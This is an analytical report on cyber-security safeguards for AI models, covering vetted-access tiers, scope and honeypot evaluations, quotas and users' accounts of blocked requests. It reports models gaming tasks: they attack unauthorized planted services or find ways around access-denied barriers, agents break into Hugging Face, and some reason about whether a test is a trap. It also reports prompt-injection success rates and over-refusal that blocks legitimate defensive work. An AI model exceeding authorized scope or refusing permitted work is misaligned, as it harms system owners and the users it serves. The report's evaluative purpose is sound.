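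The same gap appeared in a test with a real internet connection. AISI had told agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. It also gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, but its instructions didn't explain how they could use that access. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another lab's models. AISI thinks the missing instruction may have contributed to them.

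OpenAI has also tested written limits in simulated office work, where a model could send messages, make purchases or change data. It compared runs with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. The tests didn't involve security work, but they show that an instruction's effect depends on the model.

| Test and written limit | Model | Went wrong without the limit | Went wrong with it |
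|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated cyber evaluation; internet ruled out | GPT-6 Astra | 12.0% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's office tasks; confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI's office tasks; confirmation policy | GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's honeypot test; deployment safety instructions | GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% | 0% |

The confirmation policy helped Sol a lot, especially with unauthorized transactions, which fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra had less room to improve because its training had already removed most of the bad outcomes. Yet Astra improved greatly in AISI's test when given one clear instruction, so good general behavior in an office evidently doesn't enable a model to identify the limits of a particular security test.

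### The honeypot test of GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI developed the honeypot test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In the version for Astra, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which the model has to break into an authorized target and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. It then planted a second flag in a nearby service that was easier to break into but that the model wasn't authorized to attack. A model that kept failing at the real task could cheat by breaking into that service instead.

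At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs. These tests also ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

OpenAI used a honeypot test again when it launched GPT-6 Cyber. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without deployment safety instructions and in none with them. The earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51%.

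Most of this improvement comes from the model. Without the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber broke scope in 0.07% of runs, about 79 times less often than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which did so in 5.51%. It's much less clear that the instructions added anything. A rate of 0.07% could mean a single violation in about 1,400 runs. If so, another 1,400 runs without instructions would have a better than one-in-three chance of producing no violations. Giving the same instructions to GPT-5.6-Cyber would be a better test of their effect, because its violation rate is high enough for a drop to be visible.

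The predecessor's score of 5.51% looks surprisingly low, because OpenAI built that model from Sol, which scored 55.4%. The two figures probably come from different conditions. The September test was designed to use the hardest tasks, at maximum reasoning effort, and OpenAI may have changed the task set or the scoring by November.

The honeypot test also mainly covers unstated limits. OpenAI designed it to check whether a model would recognize that some actions are inappropriate even when they are useful and nothing blocks them. That judgment is valuable in a permissive variant, because no customer can list every system the model should leave alone. But a high score is only indirect evidence that the model will follow a detailed scope document. For Astra, OpenAI cautioned that a zero rate on two planted services didn't establish that the model would respect every real-world authorization boundary.

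Models may also behave well because their reasoning treats the task as a possible trap. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning during the September test was often about how the test worked, mostly whether the task was impossible on purpose. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra and may reason the same way.

In another OpenAI test, models met a barrier, such as an access-denied error, partway through an office task. Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and the outside controls were turned off. Still, an operator who can't accept an occasional breach should block the route to excluded systems at the network level as well as forbid access in the prompt.

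### Typed claims and verified accounts

A claim of authorization is useful evidence only if legitimate users make it more often than attackers do. In general:

odds that a requester is legitimate, given the claim = odds before the claim × (share of legitimate requesters who make it ÷ share of attackers who make it)

Suppose that nine out of ten people who ask for a certain exploit are legitimate, so the odds that a requester is legitimate are 9 to 1. If legitimate users and attackers claim authorization equally often, a claim doesn't change those odds. In the student data, only about 5% of requests from real defenders contained a claim. If 15% of attackers' requests contained one, a claim would cut the odds to 3 to 1. It would then be reasonable for a model to refuse more often after a claim, even though this would frustrate honest testers.

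Now suppose that a developer's vetting approves 80% of the legitimate requesters and 1% of the attackers. The odds that an approved account belongs to a legitimate requester are then 9 × 80, or 720, to 1. These numbers are invented, and a stolen account would defeat the check. But approval is still better evidence than a typed claim, because an attacker can type a sentence with almost no effort, while passing a review requires documents and time and carries some risk of exposure.

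Results that OpenAI published with Astra show that approval can greatly increase the share of security requests a model completes. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a flaw is real, with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Sol went from 5% to 90%. On cyber red-teaming tasks, Astra rose from 7.4% to 76.9% and Sol from 8% to 66%. Under Blue, both models completed every request to find, analyze and patch vulnerabilities.

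These gains are far larger than Sol's half-point gain on OpenAI's advanced requests in August. Astra completed only 3.5% of those requests even with Blue, so the setting evidently helps with the broad middle range of security work but not with the most aggressive requests. For Sol, Blue removes the outside filters, which, by the completion formula, must have been blocking about 17 of every 18 exploit requests that Sol was willing to answer. A persuasive system prompt would not have unblocked those requests unless the filters took it into account.

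OpenAI didn't test typed claims on the same requests, so the figures don't directly compare a claim with an approved account. An experiment could do so by sending each request four ways: with and without a claim, from both approved and ordinary accounts. Repeating it with the claim in the system prompt would show whether models actually comply more often when the claim comes from an operator.

Limits don't need the same verification as permissions, because an attacker usually gains nothing by telling a model to do less. A developer can train a model to obey a restriction from almost anyone, since a mistaken restriction usually just leaves some work unfinished. But an intruder might plant a note telling a defensive agent to skip the machine the intruder controls.

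Planted permissions are more dangerous, because an agent running a penetration test reads web pages and files that belong to the target, and any of them could contain text declaring another system in scope. The model therefore has to keep track of who wrote a permission as well as what it permits. In a test by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI security, hidden instructions of various kinds succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases when the attacker had 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for Sol.

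A developer that has approved a red team knows who the customer is, but the approval doesn't show the model which clients currently have a contract with the team. The team still has to supply that information in a written scope, and AISI's results suggest that the scope should state what is out of bounds as plainly as what is allowed.

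## Terms, quotas and account settings: what they change and what they leave alone

Usage rules, rate limits and account settings don't make a model more willing to answer, but they can stop a red team from doing its work or from getting the loosened safeguards it applied for. Even with an approved account and a clear written scope, a team can have its account suspended, run out of quota, or send its requests through a project the approval doesn't cover.

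### Permission under the rules

A developer can permit security testing in its usage policy and still block the requests automatically. Even if it lifts those blocks, it can suspend the account later.

Anthropic permits authorized testing whether or not the tester has joined its program. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization, but exempts lawful research, testing and tool development on systems that users own, have the owner's authorization to test, or can test under a bug bounty program. An unvetted tester who asks for an exploit against a client's server is therefore within the rules, even if the classifier blocks the request. Anthropic accepts that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, invited people to apply if Anthropic was blocking work they believed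 the policy already allowed.

Anthropic prohibits opening several accounts to avoid its safeguards, and it prohibits jailbreaking without its prior authorization. A tester who tricks the model into answering without that authorization breaks the policy, even with a valid contract to do the security work.

Some permitted work also stays blocked in every tier. The policy's exemption for authorized testing seems to cover a company that floods its own test server with traffic to see when it fails, but Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks in all three tiers.

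OpenAI is less explicit about authorized testing. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit the compromise or breach of "another's system" and don't mention testing with the owner's consent. They also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", which OpenAI doesn't define. Vetted users must accept the Cyber Abuse Policy, which has a clearer rule. It defines cyber abuse to include dual-use activity with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or beyond the authorization granted. It also allows them to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization.

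OpenAI may grant partners case-by-case exceptions to some restrictions, and Anthropic can adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. Such an exception changes what counts as a breach, so of the five levers, it is closest to the enforcement exemption. Neither company describes its trusted tiers as exceptions of this kind. OpenAI's example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, which needs its own approval. A government red team may therefore need that approval as well as Daybreak Red.

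### Warnings and suspensions

Neither company's program pages exempt vetted users from account penalties. Anthropic states that its Usage Policy "still applies in full" at every tier. Under that policy, it may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or throttle, suspend or terminate their access. A private contract could include an exemption, but outsiders wouldn't see it.

Approval can add a way to lose access. In its September approval email, Anthropic limited the change to the uses the customer had described when applying, and reserved the right to narrow or revoke it if the customer used it for anything else. Someone who applied to do bug bounty work could lose access over a lawful penetration test that the application didn't mention.

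OpenAI puts extra automated monitoring on the API models it rates High or Critical for cyber risk. These include GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, so customers with the most permissive models get more monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds, and it may occasionally flag legitimate research. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can contact support before the seven-day period ends.

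An organization can limit the disruption from a false alarm by sending OpenAI a unique identifier for each user. OpenAI can then suspend only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organization. For a red team of 40, identifiers could mean that one tester stops work for a week instead of all 40. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, its warnings to API customers depend on violations across the whole account, so one team's work could presumably lead to a warning for the entire company.

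Suspended users can appeal to either company, but their chances may be poor. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans from July to December 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of the number of appeals. These figures don't show how often Anthropic wrongly bans security professionals, because they cover all bans and many of the banned users had presumably broken the rules.

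Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has suspended vetted users by mistake. In a June thread on OpenAI's forum, *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, two users wrote that OpenAI had deactivated their accounts despite approving them for its cyber program. One poster later got an account back with an apology, but the paid subscription had reverted to the free plan. Security work may not have been the cause, because OpenAI was also dealing with a fault in its usage limits at the time and other posters linked their deactivations to billing. Even so, if the posts are accurate, approval didn't protect these accounts from deactivation.

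### Rate limits and weekly quotas

OpenAI limits how many requests and tokens an API customer can use per minute. The limit depends on the customer's usage tier, which rises automatically as the customer's usage and spending grow. Usage tiers are separate from trusted tiers. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the lowest usage tier required $5 in spending and the highest required $1,000.

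The table below shows the limits in OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page of its developer documentation. The last column gives the shortest possible time for a scan that uses 50 million tokens.

| Usage tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Minimum time for the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500,000 | 100 minutes |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 minutes |
| 3 | 5,000 | 2,000,000 | 25 minutes |
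| 4 | 10,000 | 4,000,000 | 12.5 minutes |
| 5 | 15,000 | 40,000,000 | 75 seconds |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the general model of the same generation has the same limits, and so does OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue*. Vetting therefore doesn't speed up a customer's scans, but spending more does. A software company with no security staff can get the top limit on Sol by spending enough.

The times in the table assume that only the token limit matters. In general:

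minimum time = the larger of (tokens ÷ tokens per minute) and (requests ÷ requests per minute)

Users reach the token limit before the request limit when their requests average more than 1,000 tokens at the lowest usage tier, or about 2,700 at the highest. An agent reading source code will usually send more than that per request. A scan takes longer than the limits alone would require, because the model needs time to write its answers and the agent has to wait for the programs it runs.

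OpenAI sets limits for organizations and projects, not individual users, so colleagues may have to share an allowance. If ten testers in one project at the lowest tier each start a 50-million-token scan at the same time, the last one to finish will take at least 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours.

The specialist model can also be less convenient for large jobs. GPT-5.6-Cyber accepts up to 272,000 input tokens per request, while Sol accepts 922,000. A 900,000-token codebase fits in one request to Sol but needs at least four to GPT-5.6-Cyber, and splitting the code could make it harder to spot a flaw that depends on distant parts of it. Sol also supports OpenAI's batch service, which queues large jobs for later, but the Daybreak models don't.

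On Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans, Mythos and Fable models together can use up to 50% of the weekly usage limit. An analyst who has used 30% of the week's limit on Fable can use at most another 20% on Mythos before buying usage credits or switching to another model. Pro subscribers need credits to use Mythos at all. The same rules apply to Fable, which anyone can use, so a vetted subscriber gets an additional model but no additional quota.

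### When speed and price matter

TrustList, a software directory that cites OpenAI's documentation, lists OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Cyber as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. That is five times GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price of $4 and $20. If 45 million of the scan's 50 million tokens are input and the rest are output, the scan costs $280 with Sol and $1,400 with GPT-6 Cyber. The real bills could be much lower, because agents often send the same text repeatedly and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for stored text with both models.

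Customers pay extra for the specialist model, not for loosened safeguards as such. In August, Lena Park reported output prices of $75 per million tokens for Daybreak Red and $30 for Daybreak Blue (*OpenAI’s Daybreak Cyber Makes Offensive AI a Premium Product Category*, 2026). Sol also cost $30 before OpenAI cut its output price by a third, so Blue customers seem to have paid the ordinary rate.

Speed and price matter most when the model will already do the work and there is a lot of it, as when agents search a large codebase for flaws. OpenAI's Linux project with GPT-6 Cyber cost $1.2 million. At the listed prices, with the same mix of input and output and no stored text, that would buy about 43 billion tokens. A customer could use them in about 18 hours at the highest limit in the table and about 60 days at the lowest, though the limits for GPT-6 Cyber may be different. Many security teams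 would run out of money long before they used that many tokens.

A higher quota doesn't help with a refused request. GPT-6 Astra would still refuse the RemoteExploitBench tasks at 40 million tokens per minute, and repeatedly sending a blocked request could push the account over the thresholds that trigger a suspension. But a team that mostly reviews its own code may get more from a higher rate limit on a general model than from a specialist model at five times the price.

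### Approval that never reaches the request

Most approvals have to be switched on, and the steps depend on the product.

| How the customer gets access | What has to happen after approval |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Nothing; access turns on automatically |
| Anthropic's Enterprise plan | An owner assigns the program to a custom role; built-in roles don't work |
| Anthropic's API console | An admin assigns it to a workspace other than the default one, and the workspace must meet the tier's security rules |
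| OpenAI's Codex app with a ChatGPT login | A workspace owner enables it for the user's role, and the user turns on Daybreak before making a request |
| OpenAI's API | An organization owner enables it for a project other than the default one, and requests use that project's key |

API customers may also have to name the access level in each request. For GPT-6 Cyber, the reported value is `daybreak_red`, and OpenAI has to approve the organization for that model separately. Setting the value doesn't switch models, so a request that names GPT-6 Sol still goes to Sol. OpenAI tells customers to use `daybreak_blue` for Sol even if they have approval for Red, the highest level.

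If the value is left out, earlier models default to the customer's highest available Daybreak tier, but starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard safeguards. A team that upgrades a working script without this value to a newer model could therefore get the general public's safeguards without changing anything else.

Customers who use a cloud provider may have to take another step or wait longer. AWS's *Daybreak Red* tells customers to request access through their AWS account team after OpenAI has approved them. Anthropic's Mythos models become available through cloud partners about five business days after approval.

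These mistakes are easy to miss because the model may still work normally under standard safeguards. A tester who gets a refusal could conclude that the trusted tier is useless when in fact it was never switched on. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends a small authorized test on a local machine, but warns that a refusal doesn't prove that access is missing.

A team can learn a lot from one test of whether Blue is on. Sol completed 5% of proof-of-concept requests with standard safeguards and 90% with Blue. If the team's test request resembles those, and the team starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Blue is on, it should raise that to about 95% after an answer and lower it to about 10% after a refusal. The test has to use a model that Blue affects, which rules out GPT-6.2 Astra.

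Exceeding a seat limit can also cut off access that was already approved. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, with no default limit for organizations with Defense Access. In the API console, every organization admin takes up a seat. A company with 70 testers and 6 admins would be one over the Red Team limit, and all its workspaces would lose access until it removed someone. For the two offensive tiers, a company can give seats only to members of the team named in its application, not to other departments.

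Identity checks, data retention and logging are conditions of access. They don't themselves change what the safeguards block, although OpenAI adds request-level blocks for API customers whose data it doesn't retain.

### Work for clients

By default, both companies' programs cover only internal work. Anthropic defines this as security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, plus the organization's independent bug bounty research. Red Team Access is meant partly for penetration testing firms, but it doesn't by itself let them use Claude on a client's systems. They need a separate approval for each service they offer, and Anthropic aims to decide on each request in about a week.

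A firm that serves clients without approval can breach the program's terms even if it has its clients' authorization, complies with the Usage Policy and gets answers to all its requests. Anthropic may remove a customer for this.

Anthropic's rules depend on how much access a client has to the model. In a managed service, a firm's staff use Claude, review the results and give the client only finished work, such as a report. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, clients use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. In early October, Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services. It has since opened applications for constrained products, but only for defensive work under Defense Access. Products that let clients write their own prompts are still not eligible.

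OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak access doesn't cover customer-facing products or security services for outside clients. Firms that want to offer these have to join its partner program, described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Partners such as Accenture, NCC Group and CrowdStrike can use Daybreak Blue or Red in products, managed services and client work, but they can't pass on access to the underlying model. A company without its own approval could therefore still benefit from a permissive model by hiring a partner, whose staff would agree the limits of the work and review the findings.

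## Reports from security professionals before and after approval

Users tend to write that a model "refused", no matter which layer stopped them. The on-screen message is usually the best clue to which layer it was.

### How to tell which layer blocked a request

OpenAI's troubleshooting guide distinguishes system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request before it completes, from refusals in which the model responds but declines to help. Anthropic's classifier notices are also fairly easy to recognize. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (Van de Meer, 2026) reproduces one from Claude Opus 5.5. According to the notice, safeguards had flagged the session, Opus 4.8 was answering instead, and the category was "cyber".

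| What the user sees | Likely cause | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| A standard notice, an API error such as `cyber_policy`, or a switch to an older model | Misuse classifier | A tier that exempts this kind of work |
| A reply in the model's own words that declines this particular task | Trained refusal | A permissive variant |
| A standard notice on work that the user's tier allows | Setup error or false positive | Checking the account first, then reporting the block |

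A classifier notice doesn't show that the model would have answered if the user had been exempt from the classifier. After a fallback to an older model, a refusal may also come from that model.

Something outside the user's prompt may trigger the classifier. Van de Meer, citing an Anthropic help page, notes that the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, stored memories and web search results. A harmless question about a folder containing an old exploit could therefore trigger a block.

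Approved users with setup errors get the same notices as the general public. In its September approval email, Anthropic told users to check first that the organization ID matched their approval, then that the activity wasn't prohibited, before reporting a false positive. OpenAI can suspend an individual's access over a missing security key even if the person is still identity-verified. It also removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts after a fault in its own verification process, so those users could have started seeing more blocks without changing anything.

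Some safeguards may take effect without showing the user a message. In June, Willison described one in Fable 5 that silently made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier AI models. Anthropic apologized and said these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did, and that the API would return a reason for each flagged request.

### Complaints from users without approval

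The June complaints about Fable 5 came in its first days on general release. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quoted an X post by Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, saying that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a veteran security researcher, complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded to Opus 4.8.

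A downgrade suggests that the classifier was responsible, and Palmiotti's complaint fits that explanation because Anthropic had given Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin. SC Media, citing the model's system card, reports that a probe screens the model's internal activity and a classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the probe flags. Suiche thought the filter was matching keywords, but a strict classifier can look much like a keyword filter from outside because security vocabulary may be enough to raise the score.

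Varin Khera, co-founder of the security company SECStrike.ai, told SecurityWeek something similar. He said that in the company's tests, terms from routine defensive work, such as "CVEs" (catalogue entries for known flaws), triggered the fallback significantly more often than the false positive rate of roughly 5% that Anthropic had reported. Both observations could be right. If security staff sent 1% of all legitimate requests and the classifier blocked every one, those blocks would make up only one of the five percentage points.

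Joining the Cyber Verification Program wouldn't have reduced the blocks any of them got on Fable 5. In June the program covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so they would have needed access to Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing. The October tiers don't list Fable models either. A vetted user gets fewer blocks by switching to Mythos, Opus or Sonnet, but presumably still gets the public safeguards on Fable.

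In *Claude Code Opus 4.7 keeps checking on malware*, a complaint from April, a programmer using Anthropic's coding tool says the model remarked at the start of each task that a file wasn't malware. It also refused to work on a program for reading web pages because it believed the user was getting around security measures. The model itself, rather than a classifier, probably wrote this refusal, perhaps influenced by the tool's standing instructions. A classifier notice wouldn't normally include a guess about what the user was doing. A classifier exemption would therefore probably not have helped.

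The most serious case came in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team tried to reconstruct the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, but the models refused much of the work, according to the Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026). Their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit almost like using one. The team then reconstructed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own servers.

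SecurityLab didn't report the team's access level or whether a classifier or the model itself stopped the work. If it was a classifier, approval might have helped, but probably only if the team had it beforehand. Even Anthropic's current target of two days for reviewing a Defense Access application is a long time during a break-in. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) calls this kind of delay a penalty on defenders, since attackers can choose models with fewer restrictions. Bianco, who works at the security research group Cisco Talos, recommends that companies arrange a backup model before an incident.

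Van de Meer's September report makes it clearer which layer was involved. Anthropic's notice appeared during a session in its coding tool, under ordinary access, when van de Meer wasn't doing offensive security work. Similar interruptions had occurred while van de Meer was tracking down a crash in the FreeBSD operating system. According to the notice, the stronger safeguards on Opus 5.5 can flag work unrelated to security.

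Anthropic's safeguards continued to block ordinary users after the company introduced its three tiers in October. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), posted on November 19, a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer worked on. Claude Code found one flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The post doesn't name the model, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*. The engineer apparently had ordinary access, and the offer of an exemption suggests that a classifier blocked the work.

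That block may have been a false positive. In October, Anthropic said all users could still use its public models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code, but warned that exploit validation (proving that a flaw is exploitable) might trigger the classifiers. The engineer later used GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, to prove the flaw existed, fix it and verify the fix. If Claude was about to prove the flaw in the same way, the block may have been intended, and Defense Access should have covered the work.

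The engineer didn't apply, objecting to the wait, the data retention and the demand for an identity document. These requirements made a competitor's model more attractive to the engineer.

### What changed after approval

The clearest before-and-after report is from AppSec Santa, a one-person security research practice. In the spring, its researcher asked Claude Code to help analyze a worm that steals credentials from developers' computers. A policy notice blocked the request and linked to the verification program. The researcher applied at noon and received approval at 3:27 p.m. Claude Code then gave a detailed technical answer to the same question.

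This is good evidence that a classifier was the obstacle and that the exemption removed it. The model, apparently Opus 4.7, answered once the classifier stopped blocking the request. However, the evidence comes from one question, and the author reconstructed the published version of the prompt from memory. Sending the prompt again shortly before approval would have helped rule out a change in the classifier or an intermittent block.

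*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, an April 2026 blog post, begins similarly. Opus 4.7's safeguards blocked a harmless question about new configuration options in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. A few days later, Anthropic approved the author for dual-use work. The author then reported that the model had written ransomware, which Anthropic still prohibited for approved users.

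If the report is accurate, neither the classifiers nor the model's training stopped a request that both should have caught. The exemption may have removed more protection than Anthropic intended, or the safeguards may have had this gap all along. The author's evidence is a screenshot, with no matching attempt from before approval, so it can't show which explanation is right. The post also doesn't establish that the program worked.

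*ANTHROPIC CVP — RUN 1* (2026) describes a more deliberate test, which the security vendor Sunglasses ran on Opus 4.7 on April 17 using its approved access. Two prompts went through, and the safeguards blocked a third that Sunglasses considered overtly malicious. Anthropic intended this pattern, but two successes are very little evidence. Even if the safeguards blocked half of all legitimate requests, two in a row would get through a quarter of the time. Without the same prompts from an ordinary account, it's also impossible to tell whether approval made any difference.

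Some approved users reported no improvement. In April, SC Media, summarizing an article in The Register, listed a complaint that Claude didn't recognize approved exemptions when used through the API. That sounds like a setup error, because Anthropic treats a customer's Claude account and API account as separate organizations, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. But a fault on Anthropic's side is also possible, and it would look the same to the user.

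Anthropic warns approved users that they may not get an answer even when their setup is correct. The warning is credible because the company has little reason to exaggerate this problem, but an approved malware analyst can't tell from it whether to expect one interruption a month or several a day.

The persistent refusals that OpenAI acknowledged in its August announcement affected researchers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. In the example OpenAI published, the model wrote the refusal itself, which suggests that some of its trained refusals remained. OpenAI was promoting a replacement and had some reason to stress the older model's faults, but its own test results support the complaint.

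The same announcement quotes Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, on early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber for vulnerability research. He said that in under a day the model had finished work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He also said that fewer unnecessary refusals helped authorized researchers keep their momentum.

Those are separate benefits, and Atkinson credited the first to better reasoning about exploits and tracking of complicated problems. OpenAI had trained the variant for skill as well as for fewer refusals, so it's unclear from the quote how much of the time saved came from fewer refusals. It's also unclear which earlier models the quote refers to. Fewer refusals could explain much of the gain if those were general models that refused part of the job, but skill probably mattered more if they were earlier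 permissive variants. The researchers may also have learned something useful during those weeks.

### Who posts, and whom developers quote

People who are blocked are more likely to write about it than people whose work goes smoothly. Suppose that safeguards interrupt 50 of 1,000 users, that 10% of those 50 post about it, and that 0.5% of the other 950 post about a good experience. There would be about five complaints and five favorable posts, although 95% of users had no trouble. SC Media's count of more than 30 complaints on GitHub in April doesn't show how common such trouble was, because it doesn't include the number of people using the tool without complaint.

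A popular post is also weak evidence of how often blocks happen. Cornelißen reports that the November complaint received over 500 points on the forum Hacker News. The votes suggest that many readers felt strongly about the subject, but a reader can vote for a post without ever having had a request blocked.

Some blocked users support the safeguards. Van de Meer thinks restricting this work is right, and AppSec Santa called its own block the right call. Both later got approval. Accounts written after approval probably come from a group friendlier to the safeguards than blocked users as a whole, because people who find the requirements reasonable are more likely to apply, and people like the November engineer go elsewhere.

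Testimonials have the opposite bias from complaints. OpenAI gave a group of trusted partners early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber and chose which of them to quote in its announcement. If 20 companies try a model and only 3 like it, the developer can still publish praise from those 3. Atkinson's account is good evidence that the variant helped at least one specialist team, but it doesn't show how much it would help a typical red team.

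Vendors' announcements of their own acceptance are even less informative. Ridge Security (2026) wrote that Anthropic had adjusted its access for exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools. Cycode announced verified access to Claude's "full dual-use capabilities". These statements describe what the program permits, and both companies could have written them before sending any requests. Cycode's use of "full" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning about continued blocks.

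A security team would learn far more about its access tier by testing 50 of its own routine requests than from any of these posts. According to SecurityLab, Bianco's first practical step is to measure how often AI refuses requests in a team's workflows. The team could log the model, access level, task and exact message for every request, including those that succeed, and then resend the same requests after approval.
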